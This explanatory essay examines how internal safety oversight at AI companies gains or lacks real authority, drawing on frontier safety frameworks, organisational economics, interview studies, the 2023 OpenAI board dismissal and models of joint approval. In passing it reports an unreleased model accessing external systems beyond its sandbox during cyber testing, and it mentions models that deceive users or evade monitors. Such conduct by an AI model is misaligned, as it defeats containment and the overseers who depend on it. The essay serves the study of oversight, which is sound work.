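# Authority, escalation, delay and dissent in the internal safety oversight of AI companies

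## What internal oversight of AI is and when it has effect

Internal oversight of AI is an AI company's checking of its own models, before and after people start to use them. The company employs or appoints the people who do it: ethics reviewers, researchers who test models for dangerous abilities, advisory groups of senior staff, and committees of the board. An oversight body is any person, team or committee with this job. Internal oversight differs from regulation, where a government does the checking, and from auditing, where outside experts do. It matters a lot at present because the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models know far more about them than anyone outside does.

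An oversight body can meet regularly and publish reports without changing anything the company does. Its effect depends on who has the authority to decide, whether concerns reach someone who can act on them, and how well the company tolerates delay and disagreement.

### From training to release

Engineers first train a model on a very large collection of text and other data, which sets the numerical values (the weights) that govern its behaviour. They then train it further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. Along the way, staff run evaluations to test what the model can do, such as finding security flaws in software, and how it behaves, such as whether it deceives users. If the results satisfy the company, its employees start using the model, and later its customers do.

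OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides this path into three stages with different safeguards. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes, which are computing environments with restricted access to other systems. During internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment (roughly, whether it acts as its developers intend) and monitors the model's behaviour closely. During external deployment, it also has to guard against misuse by customers, and against misbehaviour at a much larger scale.

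Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that risk comes from the interaction of software, hardware and governance practices, and that harm can arise even if a company never puts a model into an outside product. Within months, one of OpenAI's unreleased models accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). The incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), it showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. A release decision is therefore better understood as any decision to make a model available, whether to the public or to the company's own staff.

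Oversight may need to start earlier still. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The proposal is modeled on the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk that the aviation and nuclear power industries already use. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration for AI and concedes that making them as rigorous as they are in those industries will be hard.

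A frontier safety framework usually connects these stages. It is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Most frameworks use thresholds. The company describes a dangerous level of capability in advance, tests for it, and requires stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help is in the highest of three tiers for cyberattack. The routine tests measure only proxies for this ability. Staff then weigh other evidence, including expert testing and outside evaluations, and reach what the company calls "a holistic judgment". OpenAI commits not to deploy the model without further measures if the risk that remains after safeguards is above the level it accepts.

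Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework of a similar kind, built around capability thresholds, public goals for safety work and published Risk Reports. OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to satisfy California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice, so such frameworks are no longer purely voluntary.

People at different levels of a company take part in oversight. Specialist teams run the evaluations and build the safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a Safety Advisory Group that reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends to the company's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's older and partly overlapping policy on severe risks, leadership can accept or reject that advice, and a board committee oversees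 the decisions. Other companies arrange the approvals differently.

Outsiders cannot always tell which of these bodies exist. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### What counts as effect

An oversight body has effect when a decision, its timing or its conditions differ from what they would have been without that body. Because of the oversight body, a company might cancel a release, postpone it, or go ahead with fewer users, stronger filters or closer monitoring.

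The proviso is hard to verify because nobody observes what the company would have done otherwise. Two decisions at OpenAI in 2026 illustrate the difficulty. In August, eWeek reported, the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards. In September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework, and that this required stronger safeguards. The timing of one project changed, and so did the conditions attached to another.

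Internal oversight may have caused both changes, but a changed decision is not enough to show that it did. The case is fairly good for Astra, since the company had written the threshold down beforehand and linked it to safeguards. The cause of the pause is less clear. It came weeks after a security incident involving another company, and executives might well have stopped to fix their sandboxes even if they had no safety staff.

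The definition also includes effects that leave no trace. If engineers build better safeguards to get through a review they know is coming, the reviewers have had effect even if they approve everything. Oversight can also have effect without benefit, as when a committee holds back a harmless model for two months.

A safety team can be consulted on a decision without having any effect on it. A team that receives the evaluation results, writes a memo and presents it to the executives has taken part in the decision. But it had no effect if the executives would have made the same decision on the same day with the same safeguards anyway. Consultation matters because it is usually a precondition for effect. It is also much easier to document, through minutes, memos and sign-off forms, so it is tempting to count consultation as effect.

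Public visibility is further still from affecting decisions. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, describes companies that make strong public commitments to ethics while the people responsible for ethics have little influence inside, sometimes because their role is purely advisory. He uses "ethics suppression" to mean oversight that formally exists but has little practical effect on decisions. A public report could also be honest and useful to the public without changing the decision to release a model. Anthropic's Risk Reports give the company's reasons for going ahead with a model, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute on AI governance, points out that they let Anthropic signal that it considers industry-wide risk unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed.

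### Safety culture and high-reliability organisations

Other hazardous industries encountered the gap between rules and practice long before AI companies did, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from nuclear power. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster. The term spread without an agreed meaning, so in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) the group defined it as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensures that nuclear safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority.

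The group meant both structure and attitude. Management must provide a framework with clear lines of responsibility, adequate resources and, in large organisations, independent internal units that scrutinise safety and report to senior management. Staff must then work within the framework with "alertness, due thought and full knowledge", because good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically. The group expected every organisation to reply that it already did all this, so the group added a long list of questions for self-examination.

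The IAEA group's second review of Chernobyl, in 1992, shows why the group cared about the difference. The review shifted much of the emphasis from the operators' mistakes to the reactor's design and the wider Soviet system. The group found that many requirements of a safety culture seem to have existed in Soviet regulations, but the authorities did not enforce them. The control rods had a design fault that contributed decisively to the explosion. Staff at another plant, Ignalina, had discovered the fault in 1983. Their checking had no effect, in the sense used above, because nobody corrected the fault or took measures to compensate for it.

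In its *Safety Culture Policy Statement*, which took effect in 2011, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines nuclear safety culture as the core values and behaviours that result when leaders and individuals commit collectively "to emphasize safety over competing goals". The NRC gives production, schedule and cost as examples of goals that can conflict with safety, and all three have counterparts at an AI company with a launch date. The nine traits it lists for a positive safety culture include a questioning attitude and a workplace where staff feel free to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation.

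Both agencies define safety culture as something good, so by their definitions an organisation with bad habits lacks one. A neutral definition is more convenient for comparing companies. In this sense, safety culture is the shared attitudes and practices that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety, whether a lot or very little.

A separate line of research started with high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations with far fewer serious accidents than expected. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1998) recalls that by the 1980s, studies of organisations doing complex, hazardous work under time pressure had generally concluded that most would fail spectacularly at some point. Yet some had few accidents, and the same researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to learn why. Their original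 1987 article reported on flight operations aboard aircraft carriers, which they judged closest to the edge of what is possible of all the activities they studied.

The US Navy, which operates the carriers, lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to figures in Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. These raw counts do not separate the effect of better organisation from that of better aircraft or changes in how much the navy flew. It is also hard to decide which organisations qualify as highly reliable. Paradies (2022) quotes a test that Roberts and a colleague proposed in 1990, under which an organisation qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. An air traffic control centre could plausibly reach that number. It is hard to see how an AI company could do the count at all, because its most dangerous models are so recent and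 there is so little agreement on what a near miss looks like.

### Why culture is not enough

In *Unsafe at any AUC* (July 2026), Kroll, Smart and colleagues make the most direct attempt to apply these ideas to AI. (The title borrows from Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*; AUC is a common measure of how well a model performs on a test.) They argue that safety is a property of a whole system of people, incentives and machines, so good test scores for a model cannot establish it. They also argue that the hazards behind famous disasters were mostly well known beforehand, and that organisations failed to act on them.

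One of the cases Kroll and colleagues discuss is Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023. Its risk department ran a stress test and found that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The department then changed core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Kroll and colleagues see similar patterns in AI companies, including rewards for growth and releases, and safety reviews without veto power. They illustrate these patterns with cases but do not measure how common the patterns are. Because most of the cases are disasters, they also cannot show how many organisations with the same habits came through unharmed. Research on high-reliability organisations has the opposite problem because it started from successes.

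The warning about culture in Kroll and colleagues' paper is the most relevant part for internal oversight. They write that engineers often treat culture as something an organisation can install, like an operating system. In their view, culture shapes which safety actions are possible and which people regard as legitimate, but it does not ensure that anyone takes them. A good culture may allow a junior pilot to override a senior one, but the override's success depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. Likewise, a company may welcome critics and still ignore them. Kroll and colleagues argue that a critic without independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions may provide only the appearance of scrutiny.

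On their account, the difference comes from agreeing in advance that a certain kind of concern will be decisive, so that nobody has to win the argument again each time. They find a working example in site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. Its main tool is the error budget. Suppose a company decides that a service must be available 99.9% of the time. Over 30 days that permits about 43 minutes of failure, and once the service has used those minutes up, the company postpones launches of new features. Executives can often override the rule, but this is deliberately made difficult and requires a written review afterwards. Political disagreements still arise, but they happen earlier, when leaders set the threshold and no particular launch is at stake.

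A frontier safety framework is meant to work in a similar way, but it is weaker in some respects. A clock can measure an outage, whereas people have to judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, often with a launch approaching. Uptime also serves a company's long-term interest. Where safety runs against both the short-term and long-term interests of a company, Kroll and colleagues think the constraint must come from outside, for example from regulation.

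They also reject the framing of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, particularly for hypothetical future systems. This puts them at odds with the companies' frameworks, since OpenAI's, for example, covers loss of control over a model. Their point about authority does not depend on this disagreement, because someone has to act on a warning whether it concerns a biased medical model or a model that evades its monitors.

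### A hypothetical launch

In a hypothetical case, an AI company plans to launch a new model in nine days. The company's evaluation lead sees signs of a serious fault in the model and estimates a 10% chance that the fault is real. A proper test would take three weeks. Four levels of management separate the evaluation lead from the person who will decide whether to release the model.

If the test starts today, it will end twelve days after the planned launch, so the company must either delay the launch or go ahead without the result. The lead estimates a 10% chance that something is wrong, which may be far too high if the fault would be bad enough. But the concern is easy to dismiss because there is probably no fault.

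If the company postpones the launch because of the warning, or gives the model only to a small group of users until the test is finished, the lead has had an effect, even if the fault turns out not to exist. If the decision-maker reads the lead's memo but launches on schedule to the same users with the same safeguards, the company has only consulted the lead. If it later describes the concern in a public report, it has made its oversight visible. A strong safety culture would make the lead more likely to write the memo, but it would not by itself change the launch date.

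Who actually decides whether to launch, and can anyone else block it? Will the concern reach that person within nine days, and how much of it will remain after four managers have passed it on? Who can make the company wait three weeks for an answer that will probably be reassuring? Will the lead dare to object when they could lose their job and are probably wrong?

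## Formal authority and real authority

The executive who signs off the release in that example may not actually decide whether it goes ahead. An executive who has an hour to read a summary of the test results will probably approve whatever the product team recommends. The executive then has formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, while the product team has real authority, effective control over the outcome.

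Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built an economic model of this distinction. They point out that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that these executives often rubber-stamp projects from the divisions below them. They attribute this to differences in information. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but usually won't if the subordinate knows much more and the two want similar things.

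### How the model works

In the model, a superior and a subordinate choose one of several projects, or none. At first, neither can tell the projects apart. In an AI company, the superior could be an overseer with the right to decide on a release, and the subordinate could be the product team. The projects would be different ways to release a model, such as to everyone next week, to a few hundred testers, or to everyone in two months with stronger filters. The overseer's favourite option is worth B to the overseer, and the team's favourite is worth b to the team. The two favourites may be the same option.

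Both the overseer and the team can work to find out how good the options are. The overseer learns everything with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The team learns everything with probability e.

If the overseer learns the facts, it picks its own favourite option, whatever the team proposes. If only the team learns them, it proposes its favourite and the overseer accepts, because that option is on average worth something to the overseer too, and at least one other option is bad enough to make a blind choice dangerous. If neither learns anything, they do nothing. The overseer always has the formal right to decide, but the team has real authority when only the team is informed, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

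Suppose that e is 0.9 and E is 0.2. The team's proposal then determines the outcome in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases. If the overseer hires more staff and raises E to 0.6, the team's share falls to 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%, provided e stays the same.

In the model, e falls as E rises. Acquiring knowledge takes the team time and effort, and it gets the team its favourite option only when the overseer is uninformed. The benefit per unit increase in e is therefore (1 − E)b, which shrinks as E rises. Engineers who expect their overseer to overrule them have less reason to investigate. How far e falls depends on how the effort required grows with e. If it grows with the square of e (a common simplification), e is proportional to 1 − E, so cutting 1 − E from 0.8 to 0.4 cuts e from 0.9 to 0.45.

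| | Overseer decides | Team's proposal decides | Nobody knows enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.2, e = 0.9 | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| E = 0.6, e still 0.9 | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| E = 0.6, e falls to 0.45 | 60% | 18% | 22% |

In the last row, closer checking gives the overseer much more control but lowers the chance that anyone knows the facts from 92% to 78%. The overseer benefits overall if the two sides disagree enough. With these numbers, and ignoring the cost of checking, it benefits if the team's favourite is worth less than about 74% as much to the overseer as the overseer's own favourite. An overseer with good reason to distrust the team should therefore check closely and accept that the team will investigate less.

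Aghion and Tirole also examine what gives a subordinate more real authority while the superior keeps the formal right. One factor is overload, since a superior with many subordinates can learn little about each one's projects. In their model, a firm does best by overloading its superiors somewhat, because this convinces subordinates that taking initiative is worthwhile. That may suit a company that wants new products, but it is troubling for one that wants careful safety review.

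Urgency has a similar effect. The less time there is before a product becomes obsolete, the more cursory the superior's investigation. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors and outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to approve the document if they get involved only once it arrives. They add that a subordinate whose favourite project differs from the superior's may have a reason to submit it late, so a late proposal may deserve extra scrutiny. (They suggest this without modelling it formally.)

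A subordinate whose aims differ greatly from the superior's may also withhold information, because an informed superior can overrule the subordinate. This is probably the most serious problem for safety reviewers, who often depend on the product team for access to the model and an explanation of how it works.

### How well the model fits AI review

Aghion and Tirole wrote about organisations in general, so applying their model to AI review is an interpretation. They offered only casual evidence for its predictions, and some of its assumptions fit AI companies badly. Many reviewers only advise, so the superior in the model corresponds to the executive they advise, and the reviewers are one way that executive can raise E. The model also assumes that nothing happens when nobody knows the facts, but a company that has already announced a launch date may well go ahead.

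The claim that checking discourages effort also has limits. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ordinary monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as when a taxpayer cheats or a manager embezzles, and closer checking makes people behave better. Some AI review is ordinary monitoring, such as checking whether a team ran the required tests and reported the results honestly, and the model gives no reason to do less of it. But finding unexpected dangers in a new AI system takes initiative, and engineers may stop looking for them if they expect the reviewers to do all the searching and make all the decisions.

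An uninformed overseer has to rubber-stamp the team's proposal only if the overseer prefers any of the team's serious proposals to doing nothing. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe a case where one of those proposals would cause the superior a loss and the team can prove which one it is. The superior can then refuse to approve anything until the team has ruled out the harmful option. A safety case works in roughly the same way, because the developer has to supply the evidence and the reviewer does not need to know as much as the engineers. But the reviewer must be able to check the evidence, and the company must be willing not to release the model if the evidence is missing.

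### Decoupling and ethics washing

Sometimes a reviewer has all the relevant information and still has no effect. One explanation is decoupling, in which organisations adopt formal policies and structures partly because outsiders expect them, then keep them separate from their daily work. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described this in 1977. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school principal who introduces a formal scheme to improve teaching but rarely visits classrooms to see whether teachers follow it.

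Ali and colleagues use a later distinction between two forms of decoupling. In the first, practice departs from policy, as when a company announces that it reviews every model and then skips the reviews. In the second, people follow the policy but it does little for its stated purpose, as when the reviews take place but barely change the products. They think AI ethics is especially prone to the second form, because its results are hard to measure and a company that openly ignored its published policy would look dishonest.

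Ethics washing means inventing or exaggerating a company's interest in ethics, usually to protect its reputation. Accusing a company of ethics washing means questioning its motives, whereas decoupling can develop without anyone intending it. Ali and colleagues consider ethics washing too simple an explanation of their findings, because ethics staff did change some products, though inconsistently.

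The nine-day launch can illustrate the differences. Suppose that the executive approves the launch because a manager cut the 10% estimate from the summary. The problem is missing information, and a direct line to the evaluation lead might solve it. Now suppose that the executive reads the full memo, agrees that the concern is serious, and launches on schedule because launches always go ahead after the review. More information would not help, since the company has decoupled the review from the decision. If the company created the review mainly in order to advertise it, that is ethics washing, even if a stubborn reviewer occasionally gets something changed. (Frimpong's term "ethics suppression" could apply in all of these cases.)

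Real companies are rarely this clear-cut. A product team that does not want a review to matter can withhold information from the reviewer, so a reviewer's lack of information may be a symptom of decoupling.

### What ethics staff say about their influence

Most evidence on real authority in AI review comes from interviews with the people who do the work. The three studies below cover 2019 to 2023 and are best treated as historical evidence.

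For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. All of them worked on "responsible AI", a broad term for efforts to make AI systems fair, accountable and safe. Fourteen worked on it alone, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Interviewees most often described organisations that acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press. It was often unclear whose job the work was. Several interviewees said that colleagues listened to them because they were senior, while a data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team said that "more senior people are making the decisions".

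Rakova and colleagues then presented early results at a conference workshop, where 13 small groups discussed how a company might do better. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from employees to board members, to have a power to stop a system that no one could overrule. This shows what people in the field felt they lacked, but not whether such a power would work.

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and workshops in 2022. Interviewees mostly found product teams friendly, but product managers controlled the time and money and resisted recommendations that might delay a launch. Companies judged teams by figures such as revenue or monthly users, so ethics staff had to show in numbers that a harm would cost more than preventing it. One former intern, whose job was to find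 such evidence, never saw any that was strong enough.

These staff had no formal authority, so they relied on persuasion and personal relationships. Their influence was fragile because companies often reorganised teams. The same intern had three different bosses in three months. An ethics reviewer could spend half a year winning over a product manager and then lose that relationship in a reorganisation.

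Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. The sample is tiny but useful because it does not rely on ethics staff, who might blame others for their disappointments.

For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 US-based practitioners from eight companies between February and July 2023. Some companies had by then made ethics review a standard step before release, but the study found that ethics staff had much more control over identifying and measuring problems than over getting them fixed. At one company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, a scientist brought in three months before a major launch was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

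"Minimum viable ethics" refers to the narrow set of changes that do get through, which tend to be those that the law requires, that also improve the product, or that a public crisis has made urgent. Legal arguments worked best. One participant said that a single lawyer declaring something a regulatory requirement would override any amount of disagreement from executives. Ethics staff could in effect borrow formal authority from the law, but only for problems that the law covered. Some complained that legal compliance had taken over their team's agenda.

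Some of what Ahlawat and colleagues report fits Aghion and Tirole's model well. Product teams sometimes kept release dates secret. One participant had to write custom scripts to collect data from a product because the team had not provided access to the version that users would see. In other cases the information was available. One company built a fairness measure into the system its engineers used to test product changes, but a participant remarked that getting people to act on it was a separate problem.

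Formal procedures helped somewhat. Where every product had to pass a review, teams expected it and thought about possible harms beforehand. Ethics staff at these companies also had a stronger position in negotiations, and reviewers could require essential changes before release and leave those that would take longer for later.

Many participants also did not think they should have the final say. They saw their job as giving good analysis to product managers, who had to weigh it against cost and usefulness. This view is reasonable, since a reviewer who is accountable only for harm has little reason to care about a product's benefits. Low real authority is therefore not always something companies impose on unwilling staff.

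All three studies are small and rely on volunteers' accounts of their own influence. Many of the people Ali and colleagues approached declined, often citing confidentiality agreements. The studies also deal mostly with problems such as unfair treatment of different groups of users. The companies in Ahlawat and colleagues' study were mainly business software and social media firms, and the interviews ended before most of today's frontier safety frameworks existed. A team that tests for dangerous cyber capabilities at a frontier company may well have more influence than these interviewees did.

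More recent work suggests that formal structures have since grown considerably. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft. Studies from before 2023 mostly described improvised efforts by individual enthusiasts. Later ones report dedicated jobs, compulsory checklists, internal audits and oversight boards, and at some companies good documentation now counts towards a person's performance targets. In one of the few studies to follow the same people over time, a researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They thought people in general had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

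Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Deng and colleagues also cite several studies, some as recent as 2025, in which leaders resisted this work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Practitioners in two recent studies said they had time for only superficial checks for bias. Some feared that their reviews were turning into box-ticking.

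This roughly fits the second form of decoupling, in which companies carry out reviews that change little, but the evidence is suggestive at best. The count of 120 papers covers the whole period, so it cannot show whether the problem is getting better or worse. About two thirds of the studies used interviews, only three observed people closely at work, and two ran controlled experiments. The literature therefore provides much more evidence about how much influence practitioners feel they have than about whether their work changes products.

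### The OpenAI board in November 2023

Ethics staff usually lack formal authority, but the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had plenty of it, including the right to dismiss the company's chief executive. The board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

Much of what is public about the directors' reasons comes from testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said there was no single cause. According to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026), she described a pattern of behaviour by Altman related to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was also on the board, had raised concerns with her. He testified that he spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" for the directors, RTÉ reported. Mira Murati,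 the technology chief who briefly replaced Altman, told the court that he would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

The board had little real authority well before the dismissal. In their live coverage of the trial, Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported that Toner found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised that nobody had told her, because she was used to the board not being very informed. In terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, her E for that launch was zero, so she could not object to it beforehand.

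When the directors dismissed Altman, by contrast, they had evidence, made up their own minds and used their formal right to remove him. He returned five days later after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Natasha McCauley, a director since 2018, resigned after his reinstatement, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

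The staff had real authority because OpenAI could not train or run its models without them, and they could leave. Microsoft, a major investor that also supplied computing power, made leaving easier. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company had asked the board for clarity while preparing to hire Altman and other OpenAI staff if necessary. The board could insist on its decision, but it risked losing most of OpenAI's staff.

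In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, real authority comes from having better information, which does not explain this. The model leaves out quitting because the superior's choice never leaves the subordinate worse off than having no project. Aghion and Tirole note that the right to quit starts to matter when the superior's preferred choice could seriously harm the subordinate. Many OpenAI employees apparently felt that the dismissal seriously harmed them.

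People still disagree about what happened. Altman says there were "misunderstandings". ABC7 News reported that he testified he had not been trying to deceive the board, and that he criticised how it handled his removal. If he is right, the staff corrected a mistake, and the episode is weak evidence about whether a board can enforce a well-founded decision. Sutskever's later regret over his role partly fits this account, but he did not disown the memo he had written about Altman, and he confirmed in court that it was his.

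The former directors' testimony suggests a more worrying interpretation, in which they tried to hold a chief executive to account for resisting oversight and he won because the people who wanted him back could threaten the company. In a third account, Microsoft played the leading role. Musk's lawyer called Nadella instrumental in Altman's return and in the choice of a new board, but Nadella denied demanding the reinstatement and said that Microsoft wanted to stabilise OpenAI. None of these accounts is disinterested, since Musk owns a competing AI company and the other witnesses had reputations to protect.

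The threat of a walkout seems to have been decisive on any of these readings, but the board may not have been bound to lose. It might have kept to its decision if it had had a trusted successor, an explanation that persuaded the staff and an understanding with Microsoft. A single case cannot show how much of the failure came from poor preparation and how much from a lack of power that no preparation would have fixed.

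It is also weak evidence about release decisions, because the directors were removing a popular leader over doubts about his honesty, not stopping a particular model. OpenAI's current safety committee, for example, might win support for a delay more easily if staff could examine the test results themselves. But employees who stand to gain a lot from a launch might still side with the executives.

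## Who must agree before a model is released

Dismissing the chief executive is a drastic way to influence a release. Most oversight bodies have a narrower right, and its exact form matters, especially when time is short.

A sole decision is one that a single person or body can make without needing anyone else's agreement. Joint approval means that two or more parties must each agree. A veto is the right to block a decision that others have approved. An adviser has a right to be heard but cannot block a decision. Delegated authority is decision-making power that someone more senior has granted and can take back.

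Joint approval and a veto both let a reviewer stop a launch, but they differ in what happens if the reviewer does nothing. Suppose that in the nine-day example a safety committee is busy and has not read the evaluation lead's memo by launch day. Under joint approval the company cannot launch yet, but if the committee has only a veto, the launch goes ahead. A veto is therefore useless to reviewers who find out too late, as OpenAI's directors did with ChatGPT. Under joint approval the product team has to get an answer, although it may then press the committee to approve quickly.

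One body can have several of these rights. For example, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises on whether to deploy a model, but in unclear cases it can make the final decision on whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model.

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) treats what kind of say a board has as one of several choices a company must make. Others include the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members and resources. The paper lists options and discusses how each affects the board's ability to reduce risk, but doesn't recommend a single design. The choices depend on each other, since a binding vote is of little use to a board that has no staff to investigate what it is voting on.

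### Two reviewers

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, worked out how requiring more people to agree affects mistakes. They compared a hierarchy, where a project needs approval at every level, with a "polyarchy", where any one of several decision-makers can approve it. They were writing about whole economies, where an inventor rejected by one firm can try another, but the same reasoning applies to two people reviewing an AI model.

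Suppose each of two reviewers approves a safe release with probability 0.8 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3, and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, a safe release passes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If either approval is enough, a release fails only when both reject it, so a safe release passes with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96 and an unsafe one with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51.

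| Rule | Safe releases that pass | Unsafe releases that pass | Passes from 90 safe and 10 unsafe proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 30% | 72 safe, 3 unsafe |
| Both must approve | 64% | 9% | about 58 safe, 1 unsafe |
| Either is enough | 96% | 51% | about 86 safe, 5 unsafe |

Joint approval stops most of the unsafe releases that a single reviewer would let through, but it also blocks more than a third of the safe ones. If one proposal in ten is unsafe, adding a second compulsory reviewer prevents 2.1 unsafe releases per hundred proposals and blocks 14.4 safe ones. The second reviewer is worthwhile if an unsafe release does more than about seven times as much harm as a safe release does good. Below that ratio, it is better to let either reviewer approve a release alone. The ratio is presumably far above seven for a model that might help someone build a biological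 weapon. It may well be below seven for a new feature whose worst fault is an occasional rude answer, so a company has good reason not to send every proposal through the same committee.

Product teams also tend to resubmit blocked releases. This is desirable if they have fixed the problem. But if a team resubmits an unsafe model unchanged and both reviewers judge it afresh each time, it has a 9% chance of passing on each attempt, and after eight attempts it is more likely than not to have passed. Reviewers can prevent this by asking what has changed since they last rejected the model.

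The assumption of independent mistakes is the weakest part of the calculation. Reviewers at an AI company often read the same evaluation results, which the product team may have supplied. Suppose the team's data hides the fault in 20% of unsafe models, and every reviewer approves those. In the other 80%, the fault is visible and each reviewer independently misses it with probability 0.125. Each reviewer alone still approves 30% of unsafe models, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But two reviewers both approve 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125², or about 21%, instead of the 9% expected if all their mistakes were independent.

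A third reviewer with the same data would reduce this only to slightly more than 20%, and no number of further reviewers could bring it below 20%. If the second reviewer instead ran separate tests with unrelated blind spots, the figure would return to 9%. So a company that already has two reviewers would usually do better to give one of them an independent source of evidence than to appoint a third. (Shared data also makes reviewers agree more often about safe models, so joint approval blocks fewer of those.)

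These probabilities are invented. To measure the real ones, someone would have to know which releases were unsafe, including those that never took place. The direction of the effects doesn't depend on the particular numbers, though, so it is useful to ask of any approval chain whose agreement is necessary and where each of those people gets their information.

### OpenAI's chain

The chain starts with the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. After seeing automated test results, the group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper investigation. If the model needs safeguards, the group also checks how much risk would remain with them in place.

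The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. The group may also ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence, which would help with the problem of shared data, but the framework does not require this. Leadership makes the final decision.

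A committee with stronger rights can overrule leadership. In October 2025, OpenAI was turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. OpenAI's nonprofit would control the new corporation. California supervises charitable assets in the state, so OpenAI had to satisfy the state's attorney general. In a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, the California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object to the change, relying on a list of commitments. Several of them concern the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee.

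Under the memorandum, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. This right is valuable because the committee doesn't have to show that a model has crossed a threshold. On safety and security matters, the company's board may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

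It is less clear whether the committee has joint approval or a veto. The memorandum requires a contract that gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security, which sounds like joint approval. But the memorandum does not state that every release must wait for the committee's approval, and a power to halt releases works like a veto if the company may proceed until the committee intervenes. The contract may settle the question. If it doesn't, the difference would matter most for a release the committee has not had time to examine.

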